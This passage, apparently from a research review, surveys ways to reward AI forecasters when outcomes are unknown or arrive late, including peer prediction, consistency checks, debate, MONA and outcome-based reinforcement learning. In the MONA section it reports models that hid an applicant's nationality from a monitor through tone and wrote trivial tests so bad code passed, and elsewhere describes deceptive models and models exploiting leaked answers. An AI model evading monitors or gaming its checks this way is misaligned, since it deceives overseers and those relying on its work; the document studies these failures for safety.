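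Honest reporting depends on what each forecaster expects of the others. Someone who expects the other group to be too optimistic has an incentive to shade their own forecast towards optimism. Someone who has read an untranslated article has an incentive to ignore it if nobody in the other group will find it. To make such articles more likely to be found, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Forecasters could also be lazy or collude with a friend in the other group, so organisers have to keep membership secret and watch how people work.

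In the experiment described above, a third group heard that the prizes would go to the people whose answers were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. This group's best guesses were about as accurate as those of the group scored on real outcomes. Their median errors were −0.52 and −0.53 respectively, on a standardised scale where lower is better, compared with −0.34 for the control group. When the analysis covered the whole range that participants gave for each quantity, the group scored on outcomes did significantly better (−0.61 against −0.51).

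The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this design is closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring, because participants were predicting the answers of experts who were competing for a prize based on real outcomes. So the experiment supports using a skilled panel as a target for ordinary raters, but it doesn't show that two groups that can only predict each other will stay accurate.

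Karger and colleagues then used the full method to estimate how many American lives each of 11 policies and two bundles of policies would save from COVID-19, a question without an observable answer. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted total deaths, then predicted them again supposing the government adopted a given policy immediately. The difference is an estimate of the policy's effect. The word "immediately" makes the forecast causal and not just conditional. Without it, forecasters asked about deaths "if there is a mask mandate" may reason that mandates come when deaths are already high. A question about a job offer could likewise say "if they accept today, with all else as it is now".

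The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues consider the teams' policy ranking sound even in hindsight. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes the method for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful an explanation is. A labelling project could apply it by rewarding ordinary raters for predicting how proven forecasters would rate an answer's reasoning.

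However, convergence is weak evidence of truth. For example, superforecasters were badly wrong when they gave AI a 2% chance in the Mathematical Olympiad forecast. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who privately put the chance at 50% would have scored best by also answering 2%.

### Peer prediction with language models

Peer prediction drops the requirement for proven forecasters. It rewards an answer for helping someone predict what others will answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which they call the expert and which can be very small, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The answer that it read, known as the source, earns

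log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading)

If the source raises the expert's estimate from 40% to 60%, it scores ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If it instead lowers the estimate from 40% to 20%, it scores −0.69. The procedure does this for every pair of answers and adds up the scores.

The idea is that a model that understands a problem can show the expert both the solution and where others are likely to go wrong, whereas a confused or deceptive answer helps the expert little. If all the models and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for participants with different beliefs, provided there are many of them and they come from the same population. The theorems don't guarantee that a model's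 answer is correct, because honesty here means only that the model reports its own answer.

To test peer prediction in training, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then applied DPO to 120,000 pairs of answers, one with a high peer prediction score and the other with a low score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to grade the answers directly worked less well.

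Repairing a deliberately damaged model is easier than improving a normal one, and the same training had little effect on undamaged models. The link between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. Across subject areas in science, technology and mathematics, average score and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.66. The correlation was 0.33 across other areas and −0.56 for general knowledge. On individual answers, the best expert's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, compared with 0.24 for direct grading by the 7-billion-parameter model. Peer prediction seems most useful when every available judge is much weaker than the model it judges.

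All the questions were exam-style, and careful models can reach the right answers to such questions independently. Models forecasting a merger draw on the same news and may make the same mistake. If they do, an answer containing that mistake predicts the others' answers very well. Qiu and colleagues observed something similar with deliberate deception. When two or more of four models were deceptive, scoring with one expert favoured the deceptive answers. Scoring with a much smaller expert worked better, but the results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

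### Probabilities that contradict each other

A forecast can sometimes be shown to be wrong before the outcome is known. If a merger can't close without a regulator's approval, a model's forecasts are inconsistent if they give closing a 90% chance and approval an 80% chance. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic test built from ten consistency rules of this kind. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another is that the chance of approval, times the chance of closing given approval, must equal the chance of both.

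They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event at probability a and its opposite at b, this is

−2 × log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite yields an inconsistency score of about 0.01, the chosen threshold for failing. A model that gives a 90% chance that a merger closes on time and, when asked separately, a 30% chance that it doesn't, scores 0.067. Answers of 90% and 10% score zero, even if the true probability of closing on time is 70%.

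Across a range of 2024 models, the more consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores. Consistency with the rule about conditional probabilities best predicted Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For consistency between an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. The relationship between consistency and Brier scores is partly due to stronger models doing better in general. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

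When Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with nearby figures that obeyed a chosen rule, the model became more consistent on that rule, but its accuracy and its consistency on other rules didn't reliably improve. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the consistency checks, so a reward for consistency alone would give a model no reason to be accurate. A developer could still sensibly use contradictions to decide which answers to discard or re-examine. The checks work however far off the outcome is, and Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 of them for questions that resolve in 2028.

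### More time, and an opponent

Another way to improve a label is to give the rater more time to think. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of extra time in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. More than 800 people gave probabilities that claims were true. Some claims were comparisons that people had to estimate without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others were politicians' statements, which people could research online. For the politicians' statements, each person gave a probability within 30 seconds, could revise it during the next 90 seconds, and then had another six minutes.

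Evans and colleagues had hoped to collect many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and train a model to predict what a person would conclude after proper thought. People's first answers were often 50%, and they grew more confident in one direction or the other as they worked. The slow judgments were significantly more accurate, but by less than the researchers had expected. The algorithms learned little from the data, partly because real differences between people were hard to tell from noise. The researchers describe the dataset as seriously flawed, so the result is poor evidence against the general idea.

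They also had trouble finding suitable raters. On a crowdwork site, they couldn't design a payment scheme that stopped people from entering 50% every time without tempting them to break the rules and look up answers, so they recruited volunteers who wanted to get better at estimating probabilities instead. A developer who adds a "cannot tell" button for paid raters will probably face a similar problem.

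The claims in that study were already true or false, so research could settle some of them. With a forecast, more time can at most bring the rater closer to the true odds. But if the extra time halved the spread in raters' estimates of the merger's chances, from 15 points to 7.5, a rater would pick the worse answer 9% of the time instead of 25%.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018. They reasoned that an argument is easier to judge when an able opponent is looking for its flaws. Debate is a natural remedy for the persuasive merger answer that leaves out the blocked deals, since an opponent would bring them up.

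Debate has worked best where the debaters can quote from a text that contains the answer, and no such text exists yet for a future event. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, months of argument between well-informed people hardly changed either side's estimates. Debate is therefore more promising for checking the facts and assumptions behind a forecast than for choosing between a probability of 70% and one of 90%. Asking two models to defend opposite outcomes could even do harm, because the judge has to pick a winner when the honest answer is a probability, so it would be better for each model to defend a probability.

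### When foresight is safer than the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that for some tasks a developer should leave the outcome out of the reward on purpose, whereas everything so far treats a missing outcome as a defect to work around.

They are concerned with AI agents that act over several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it:

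reward now + expected future rewards

An agent trained this way can discover a plan that scores well for reasons its designers would reject, and that no human reviewer recognises as harmful. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

reward now + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer judges how useful the agent's step is likely to be later, without seeing what it leads to. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a later trick that the overseer wouldn't understand or approve of. A foresight label on a single answer works much like this, so the argument also supports foresight labels.

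In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, which the monitor did not detect. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with suspicion. With MONA training, the model's decisions were about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

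Farquhar and colleagues then based approval of each summary on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading it, and the hidden signals returned. This version is the closest to advice, where a person acts on what a model wrote and the result is known only later. If training rewards the result, the model may learn to steer the reader through tone and emphasis, whether or not the reader would agree to that.

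In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Because it was rewarded for the whole sequence, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. A model that writes a fundraising plan and defines the plan's measure of success could likewise choose one that is easy to meet. Even with a fixed measure, rewarding doubled donations would favour a plan that pressures elderly donors if it worked.

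The opposing argument is that an agent can manipulate an overseer's predictions in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the approval itself, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. They say that the method can't fix sycophancy and needs to be combined with others that improve the overseer's judgement. MONA can also keep an agent from learning good actions whose value the overseer can't foresee. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that baffled experts and later proved brilliant, and an overseer who approved only of moves that looked sensible would have trained it not to play that one. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks developers could still detect and correct.

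The two arguments apply to different claims. A chatbot's private forecast can't make a merger close, so rewarding the chatbot based on the outcome mostly teaches it to forecast better. Rewarding outcomes becomes dangerous when an answer can affect the outcome or how someone measures it, as plans and advice do. For plans and advice, approval by a rater who understands each step offers real protection, though the rater may still be too optimistic about what the steps will achieve.

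This also limits the use of markets. If an overseer approved loan summaries according to a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without saying why. The overseer would unknowingly reward the trick. Farquhar and colleagues consider approval safer the less it depends on outcomes, but they leave open how much dependence is acceptable. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) rebuilds one of their simpler environments to study that question.

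| Method | Claims it suits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's own probability first, with separate scores | Any forecast that states a probability | The model knows much more than the rater |
| Market price or crowd average | Public questions that resolve within weeks or months | The crowd is biased, or the answer can influence the outcome |
| Reciprocal scoring | Distant outcomes, and the effects of choices that nobody may make | Skilled forecasters share an error |
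| Peer prediction | Questions that several models can work out independently; untested on forecasts | The models share an error, or half of them deceive |
| Consistency checks | Groups of related probabilities, however distant | The forecasts are wrong but fit together |
| More time or a debate | Forecasts and plans that rest on checkable facts | The remaining disagreement is about the odds themselves |
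| Approval of each step, as in MONA | Plans, advice and agents that can affect the outcome or its measurement | The step looks better to the overseer than it is |

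## Training on outcomes once they arrive

Most of those methods work around a missing outcome. Once the merger has closed or fallen through, a developer can instead compute the reward from what happened, using the probability that the model stated beforehand. No rater has to say which answer looks better. (The outcome can also decide which of two answers counts as preferred, but here it produces a numerical reward directly.)

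Waiting for outcomes is slow. If a model forecasts a June event in March, developers can't train on the result until June. Most developers avoid the wait by using events that are already over. A language model has little information about anything that happened after its developer collected the training data, so the developer can still ask it to predict a merger that closed a month later.

### Asking old questions

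Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) give a clear version of the procedure in *Future-as-Label*. They collected English-language news, picked a cutoff date and set aside everything published after it. An automated pipeline used the earlier articles to write a yes-or-no question about something that should be settled within days or weeks. The model in training read the question and the earlier articles, reasoned in writing and then gave a probability.

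A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then served as the resolver, using later news to determine whether the event had happened. It stayed unchanged during training and was never given the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues dropped any question it couldn't resolve with high confidence.

Unlike an AI rater comparing two merger answers in March, the resolver has information the forecaster lacked and does not assess the forecaster's reasoning.

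The reward was the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. Turtel and colleagues kept all forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% so no penalty could be infinite.

### One update, worked through

Nearly all the projects in this section train with group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size. An attempt therefore doesn't become more likely just because the question was easy.

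Suppose four attempts at the merger question give 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the merger closes. Their rewards are −0.69, −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, which average −0.34. The second column below shows the resulting advantages, and the third shows what they would have been if the merger had failed. The last column averages the two, weighted by a true 70% chance that the merger closes.

| Stated probability | Advantage if it closes | Advantage if it fails | Average advantage |
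|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.35 | +0.76 | −0.02 |
| 70% | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.07 |
| 80% | +0.12 | −0.16 | +0.04 |
| 90% | +0.24 | −0.85 | −0.09 |

After this "yes", the update pushes the model towards 90% and has little effect on the attempt that gave the correct probability, 70%. Seven mergers in ten will have this effect, but the other three penalise the 90% attempt so heavily that the 70% attempt gains the most on average. A single update can easily push the model in the wrong direction, so the method works only because the model trains on thousands of questions.

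### Results from 5,120 questions

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 generated questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 500 more generated questions and 293 that people had written for Metaculus, all with forecast dates in February 2025 or later.

| | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
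|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Before training, median of seven attempts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| After training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Untrained model seven times the size | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Training helped far more than taking the median of seven attempts, and more than using a much larger model. But the untrained model was a poor starting point, hardly beating the score of 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every question.

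Some of the improvement may also have come from learning that most of the events people ask about don't happen. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, reports that in one quarter of a Metaculus tournament for AI systems, only 18.8% of the questions about whether an event would happen by a given date resolved "yes". Answering 18.8% to all of them would have given a Brier score of about 0.153. The 293 questions in Turtel and colleagues' test may have had a different mix, so the comparison with 0.179 is only suggestive. Still, a lower Brier score doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

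Mantic, the forecasting company that wrote that post, has better evidence on this point. It trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. On a scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. Always answering 18.8% would have scored 22.3, well below the model's score before training. The gain was 7 points when the prompt contained research on the question and only 3 when it didn't. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because training was less stable with the log score. The reason may be that the Brier score's penalties are bounded.

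### How a standard update produces extreme forecasts

The usual version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. On mathematics problems, this keeps updates similar in size across questions, but with forecasts it cancels the benefit of a proper scoring rule.

In the merger example, the four rewards have a standard deviation of 0.22 if the merger closes and 0.59 if it fails. Dividing by the standard deviation for each outcome makes the 90% attempt's gain about 4.5 times as large, but its penalty only 1.7 times as large. The average advantages for 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% become −0.72, +0.09, +0.31 and +0.33, so the 90% attempt now does best, although the true chance is still 70%.

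Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive what the model is then learning to report. For large groups of attempts and a yes-or-no question, it is approximately

(p / s₁) / (p / s₁ + (1 − p) / s₀)

where p is the true chance, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the rewards after a "yes" and a "no". Here that gives 86%. The distortion doesn't go away when the attempts move closer together. For attempts clustered tightly around some probability, the ratio s₀/s₁ is close to the odds of that probability, under both the log score and the Brier score. A model that already says 70% is therefore pushed towards 84%, and from there towards something higher still.

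Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had identified this feedback loop for yes-or-no outcomes and tested it on real experiments. They trained a small model to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. Standard GRPO produced a calibration error of 0.29, compared with 0.04 without the division. Both versions picked the more likely result about equally often (67% and 68%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

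Over two years, forecasting projects have repeatedly produced models whose forecasts are too extreme. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model called it extremely unlikely and gave a probability of 0.000.

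Removing the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some answers then switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. The team added penalties for both, and for forecasts without an explanation. They also showed the model each question only once, in date order, because it had started to learn the outcomes themselves on a second pass. Their best version used ReMax, a related algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing, and added 100,000 generated questions. Combining seven of its attempts gave a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

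### Questions that ask who or where

A model can get a yes-or-no question right half the time with bad reasoning, and training will then reinforce that reasoning. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, by Chandak, Goel and colleagues, uses questions with many possible answers, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Its model, OpenForecaster, gives one answer and a probability that the answer is correct.

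One language model wrote three questions for each of about 248,000 news articles, with answers taken from the article. Another model rejected 60% of the questions as invalid and picked the best remaining one for each article. Over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, so the second model rewrote or rejected most of them and a text search removed the rest. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained.

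One of the rewards they tested adapts the Brier score to a single answer with stated probability q:

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct, and −q² if it is wrong

A model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence, but on hard questions that reward is close to zero. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, while "Unknown" with a stated probability of zero scores 0. A model trained on this reward wrote "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for a correct answer, which raised the average score of the 10% guess to 0.11 and reduced "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability q, so stating true confidence still maximizes the expected reward.

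OpenForecaster, which has 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 questions from May to August 2025, taken from news outlets that the training set hadn't used. Its probabilities also became more consistent overall, though the size of the change is unclear because the paper's main text gives improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures, while its detailed results give 15% and 4%. On one of the ten consistency rules, the model got worse by both measures: the probabilities it gave for an event and for its opposite contradicted each other more after training.

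### Waiting one day for the answer

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on questions about events that haven't happened yet. Every evening the system collects about 2,000 questions from 72 websites, such as whether the next high in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F, and keeps 500. The model has to search the web at least once before it gives a probability. The system stores four attempts per question. The following evening it looks up the outcomes, adds the rewards to the stored attempts and updates the model.

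The system discarded about 36% of the questions because they had no retrievable answer by then. At that rate, eight days of training provided roughly 2,600 usable questions. Han and colleagues trained three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters this way and tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from one day to the next, and Brier scores and calibration error fell.

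The outcome can't leak because nobody knows it when the model answers. The drawback is that every question has to resolve within a day. The system also doesn't block prediction markets, so a model can learn to look up the odds.

### Training the search as well as the forecast

Most earlier projects gave the model articles to read. Two papers from October 2026 instead train agents to search past news themselves. In Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, an agent forecasts the same question on several dates before it resolves, each time searching the news available on that date. Each forecast is scored against the eventual outcome, so 1,028 events provided 3,965 training tasks.

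They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. On 230 later events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and its top choice was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. This version of the Brier score adds up the errors for every possible outcome, and giving all outcomes equal probability would score 0.771. Training with only one date per event gave a Brier score of 0.668. Using several dates instead of one helped most on forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

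Ye and colleagues then checked whether the agent had become better at finding evidence or at using it. They saved the articles that the agent found before and after training, and had both versions forecast from each set without searching. Using the trained agent's articles improved the score by about 0.015, while using the trained agent as the forecaster improved it by about 0.06. Two outside models also did slightly better with the trained agent's articles. So the agent's searches improved, but most of the gain came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

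Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 2,113 Polymarket questions. The model could search the web up to three times, open pages and look up financial data, but it couldn't see the market price. After training, its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it answered nearly every question, up from 79%. It also tried fewer searches per question, 2.25 instead of 3.8.

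In Afifi and colleagues' main result, the trained model beat four leading commercial models, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.5. A gap of 0.002 on 265 questions is negligible. More importantly, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250, better than any of the models. The team deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those that the market put between 10% and 90%, but the market itself scored 0.189. The study is good evidence that training improved calibration, but not that the resulting forecasts are useful without a market price.

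### When the answer leaks into the question

Every project that uses past events depends on hiding the outcome from the model. Leaks in the test questions inflate a model's score, and leaks in the training questions also change what it learns, because finding the answer in the text earns more reward than forecasting. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 generated questions without removing the leaks, it became worse at forecasting. *Curating the Future*, the later conference version of their paper, focuses mainly on this need for careful selection.

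Search engines are a common source of leaks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's option to show only pages from before a given date, using 393 resolved questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after the date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. This happens because publishers update old pages and sidebars link to new stories. A model had a Brier score of 0.10 with leaky pages and 0.24 with clean ones. That difference is larger than any training gain on yes-or-no questions described above.

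The model may also remember the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model may know about events after its published cutoff date. When they told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was a month later, it described the November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. It might have guessed, because newspapers had already discussed the visit in October. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify when they learned something.

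Even a question with no other flaws can reveal its answer by being in the dataset. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a developer already had the answer in 2025, it had to be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had this flaw, and at least 10% in another.

Filtering can also deprive a model of current information. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed results with late dates and had a language model check the rest. They published the trained model's work on a June 2026 question about whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected the two pages that the model tried to open. With only old search results left, its reasoning considered whether Trump would soften his position "if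 elected". It gave a probability of 20%, and no meeting took place, but the forecast was hardly based on the news of June 2026.

### Wrong verdicts and convenient questions

Resolvers make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) describes a language model that summarised the news on whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025. Although the model wrote the summary in October, with access to everything that had happened, it counted strikes from the day the ceasefire began as violations and concluded that the answer must be "yes". The market price at the time implied a 0.6% chance. The model was supplying background rather than settling the question, but a resolver must also apply exact wording to messy reports.

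Turtel and colleagues correctly point out that the resolver isn't shown the forecast, so the model can't learn to influence how it resolves the question. They conclude that resolver errors only add noise, but errors in one direction also shift the training target. If a resolver misses one in ten of the events that happened because it finds no report of them, mergers with a 70% chance of closing will be recorded as closing 63% of the time, and a proper scoring rule will train the model to forecast 63%.

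The need for a clear outcome also limits which questions can be used for training. Chandak and colleagues kept only short answers that weren't numbers, and almost two thirds of these were names of people or places. Politics, cryptocurrency and finance make up about three quarters of Afifi and colleagues' training questions. None of these datasets can include a rail line's passenger numbers in 2036, because they aren't known yet.

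Writing questions from later news reports distorts the selection further, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that simple classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such dataset. Many were also too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by writing their questions from articles published before the cutoff, though they still had to discard any they couldn't settle.

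### How much a single outcome can teach

Levy tested how much worse a model learns from single outcomes than from correct answers, using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. The first model earned more reward the closer it came to the correct number. For the second, a random draw replaced the correct number with a target of 100 or 0. If the correct number was 30, the target had a 30% chance of being 100. The third model was rewarded only for using the right format. After 512 examples, the first model got about 75% of the problems right. The second got 65% right on average, compared with about 67.5% for the third, so the random outcomes had taught it nothing useful.

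Levy also tried real questions that had already resolved, and the models ended up answering 50% to everything. Rewarding them for matching market prices worked much better, though prices are only a proxy for the truth. But all these experiments used GRPO with the division by the standard deviation, and Levy accepts in an October 2026 note that this weakens the results on outcomes. Single outcomes are noisy, which slows training, but without the division Bereket and Leskovec's models still learned well-calibrated probabilities from them, using 10,000 simulated questions in one experiment and real gene data in the other.

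Outcomes that depend on each other are harder to average out. Turtel and colleagues' training period included an American presidential election, which would have affected many political and economic questions at once. A model could do well on all of them by learning who won, so the 5,120 questions may amount to far fewer independent examples.

### From forecasts to advice and plans

There is very little evidence that training on yes-or-no questions improves open-ended advice. None of the training studies above had anyone follow a model's advice or carry out its plans. They did test whether the training transferred to other kinds of question, with mixed results.

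Han and colleagues trained only on yes-or-no questions, then tested their models on a daily set that also included multiple-choice and numerical questions, such as the price of hogs in China. All three models improved. Chandak and colleagues found less transfer. They trained the same starting model on 20,000 questions, either yes-or-no or open-answer, then tested it on open-answer ones. They used a version of the Brier score where higher is better and an answer given with zero confidence scores 0. Yes-or-no training raised the model's score from −0.009 to 0.004, while open-answer training raised it to 0.086. The open answers are only a few words long. Chandak and colleagues left out longer forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

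Calibration seems to transfer to other subjects better than knowledge of what will happen. OpenForecaster also became better calibrated on general tests of facts and science, which involve no forecasting. This could help an adviser know when to say "I'm not sure", but knowing which job to recommend requires more than calibration.

A model can lose the benefit of training when it is used under different conditions. Ye and colleagues trained their base model with OpenForecaster's method, which supplies the articles, and then let it run its own searches. It searched less than the base model did, and its Brier score was worse on their main test (0.765 against 0.731) but better on a second benchmark.

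Good advice also requires skills that forecasting doesn't. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), language models advised a player in a simulated world of rival cities. Two models, Opus and Sol, scored lower than a third, Kimi, at forecasting, but their advice led to larger estimated gains. They more accurately inferred what opponents believed and which way an action would change things. In one game, Opus detected that the player had mistaken a conditional risk for a certainty, and its advice to spend the remaining gold on one defender saved two cities.

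*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) offers similar evidence. The researchers asked models for probabilities, then changed only the stakes and the description of the decision. Models needed separate training to keep their probabilities fixed and choose the action with the best expected result. That skill often carried over to new subjects, but it came from training on decisions, not on outcomes.

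A direct test would give the same planning requests to a model before and after outcome-based training, have people carry out both sets of plans, and compare the results. In Si and colleagues' study of research ideas, carrying out each plan took about a hundred hours of work.

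## Turning resolved outcomes into preference labels

A developer can also use outcomes to relabel comparisons it may already have, without computing a numerical reward. In retrospective relabelling, the developer keeps each pair of answers, waits until the outcome is known, and marks whichever answer turned out better. The new label has the same format as the old one, so the developer can use it for DPO or to fit a reward model. For the merger, someone would check in July whether the deal closed on time and mark one of the two March answers as preferred.

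Retrospective relabelling changes only the verdict and keeps the question the same. Hindsight experience replay, an older reinforcement learning technique with a similar name, changes the goal instead. Researchers at OpenAI introduced it in 2017. If a robot arm tries to push a puck to one spot but pushes it to another, the training data treats the second spot as the goal, so the attempt counts as a success. For the merger, this would mean moving the deadline in the question until the answer was right.

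### Preferring the forecast that came closer

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, 2025) automated the whole procedure a few months before their group turned to numerical rewards. They collected 12,100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. The 9,800 training questions resolved between July and mid-December 2024, and the 2,300 test questions resolved between 25 December 2024 and 23 January 2025.

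Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, both open models with 14 billion parameters, read news summaries gathered 14 days before each question resolved, reasoned in writing and gave a probability. Each model then tried again, up to four times, until it gave a different probability. This left 9,427 pairs, and the forecast closer to the outcome became the preferred answer in each pair. If the event didn't happen, for example, a forecast of 5% was preferred to one of 10%. The team trained each model on its pairs with DPO and trained a control version on the same pairs with random labels.

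| Brier score on the test questions | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.221 | 0.212 |
| After training on random labels | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| After training on closer-wins labels | 0.200 | 0.197 |

The two trained models improved on the originals by about 10% and 7%, and both did significantly better than their controls. They also matched GPT-4o, a much larger model that scored 0.196.

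The random-label control rules out that the models improved just by seeing the news in the training data, but they may still have learned something crude from the labels. If most of the training questions resolved "no", as questions of this kind often do, the lower of the two forecasts was usually the preferred one, and a model could have improved by lowering all its probabilities.

Turtel and colleagues report the shares of very good and very bad forecasts, but no calibration measure. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, training raised the share of questions with a Brier score below 0.05, where the model gave the actual outcome a probability above about 78%, from 23.2% to 32.8%. The share with a score above 0.5, where that probability was below about 29%, rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Phi-4 changed in the same way, and both models made about nine more very good forecasts for each additional very bad one.

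So the models became more confident, and much of the extra confidence was justified, but it is unclear whether they became overconfident. The figures imply that when the trained DeepSeek model gave one side a probability above 78%, that side won at least 79% of the time. This would be good calibration if most of those forecasts were near 80%, but it could be serious overconfidence if most were near 95%.

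### When the closer forecast is the worse one

Labeling by "closer wins" can encourage overconfidence because it is not a proper scoring rule. In the merger example, the 90% answer is closer whenever the deal goes through, so the worse forecast wins 70% of the labels. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels scores the worse forecast higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β at 0.1, the value Turtel and colleagues used, a model that started with an even mix of the two answers and reached the optimum would give the 90% answer more than 99.9% of the time.

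The Brier score discourages overconfidence by penalising large errors heavily, as Turtel and colleagues note, but a preference label records only which forecast did better, not by how much. The 90% answer loses by a lot when the merger fails and wins by a little when it closes, yet each result produces one label. Ranking the pair by log score would give the same labels.

The closer-wins rule favours the worse of two forecasts in most labels only when the true chance of the event, p, lies between 50% and the midpoint of the two forecasts. The higher forecast wins whenever the event happens, so it wins most labels if p is above 50%. But it has the better expected Brier score only if p is above the midpoint.

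| The two forecasts | Midpoint | True chances for which most labels favour the worse forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 50% | None |
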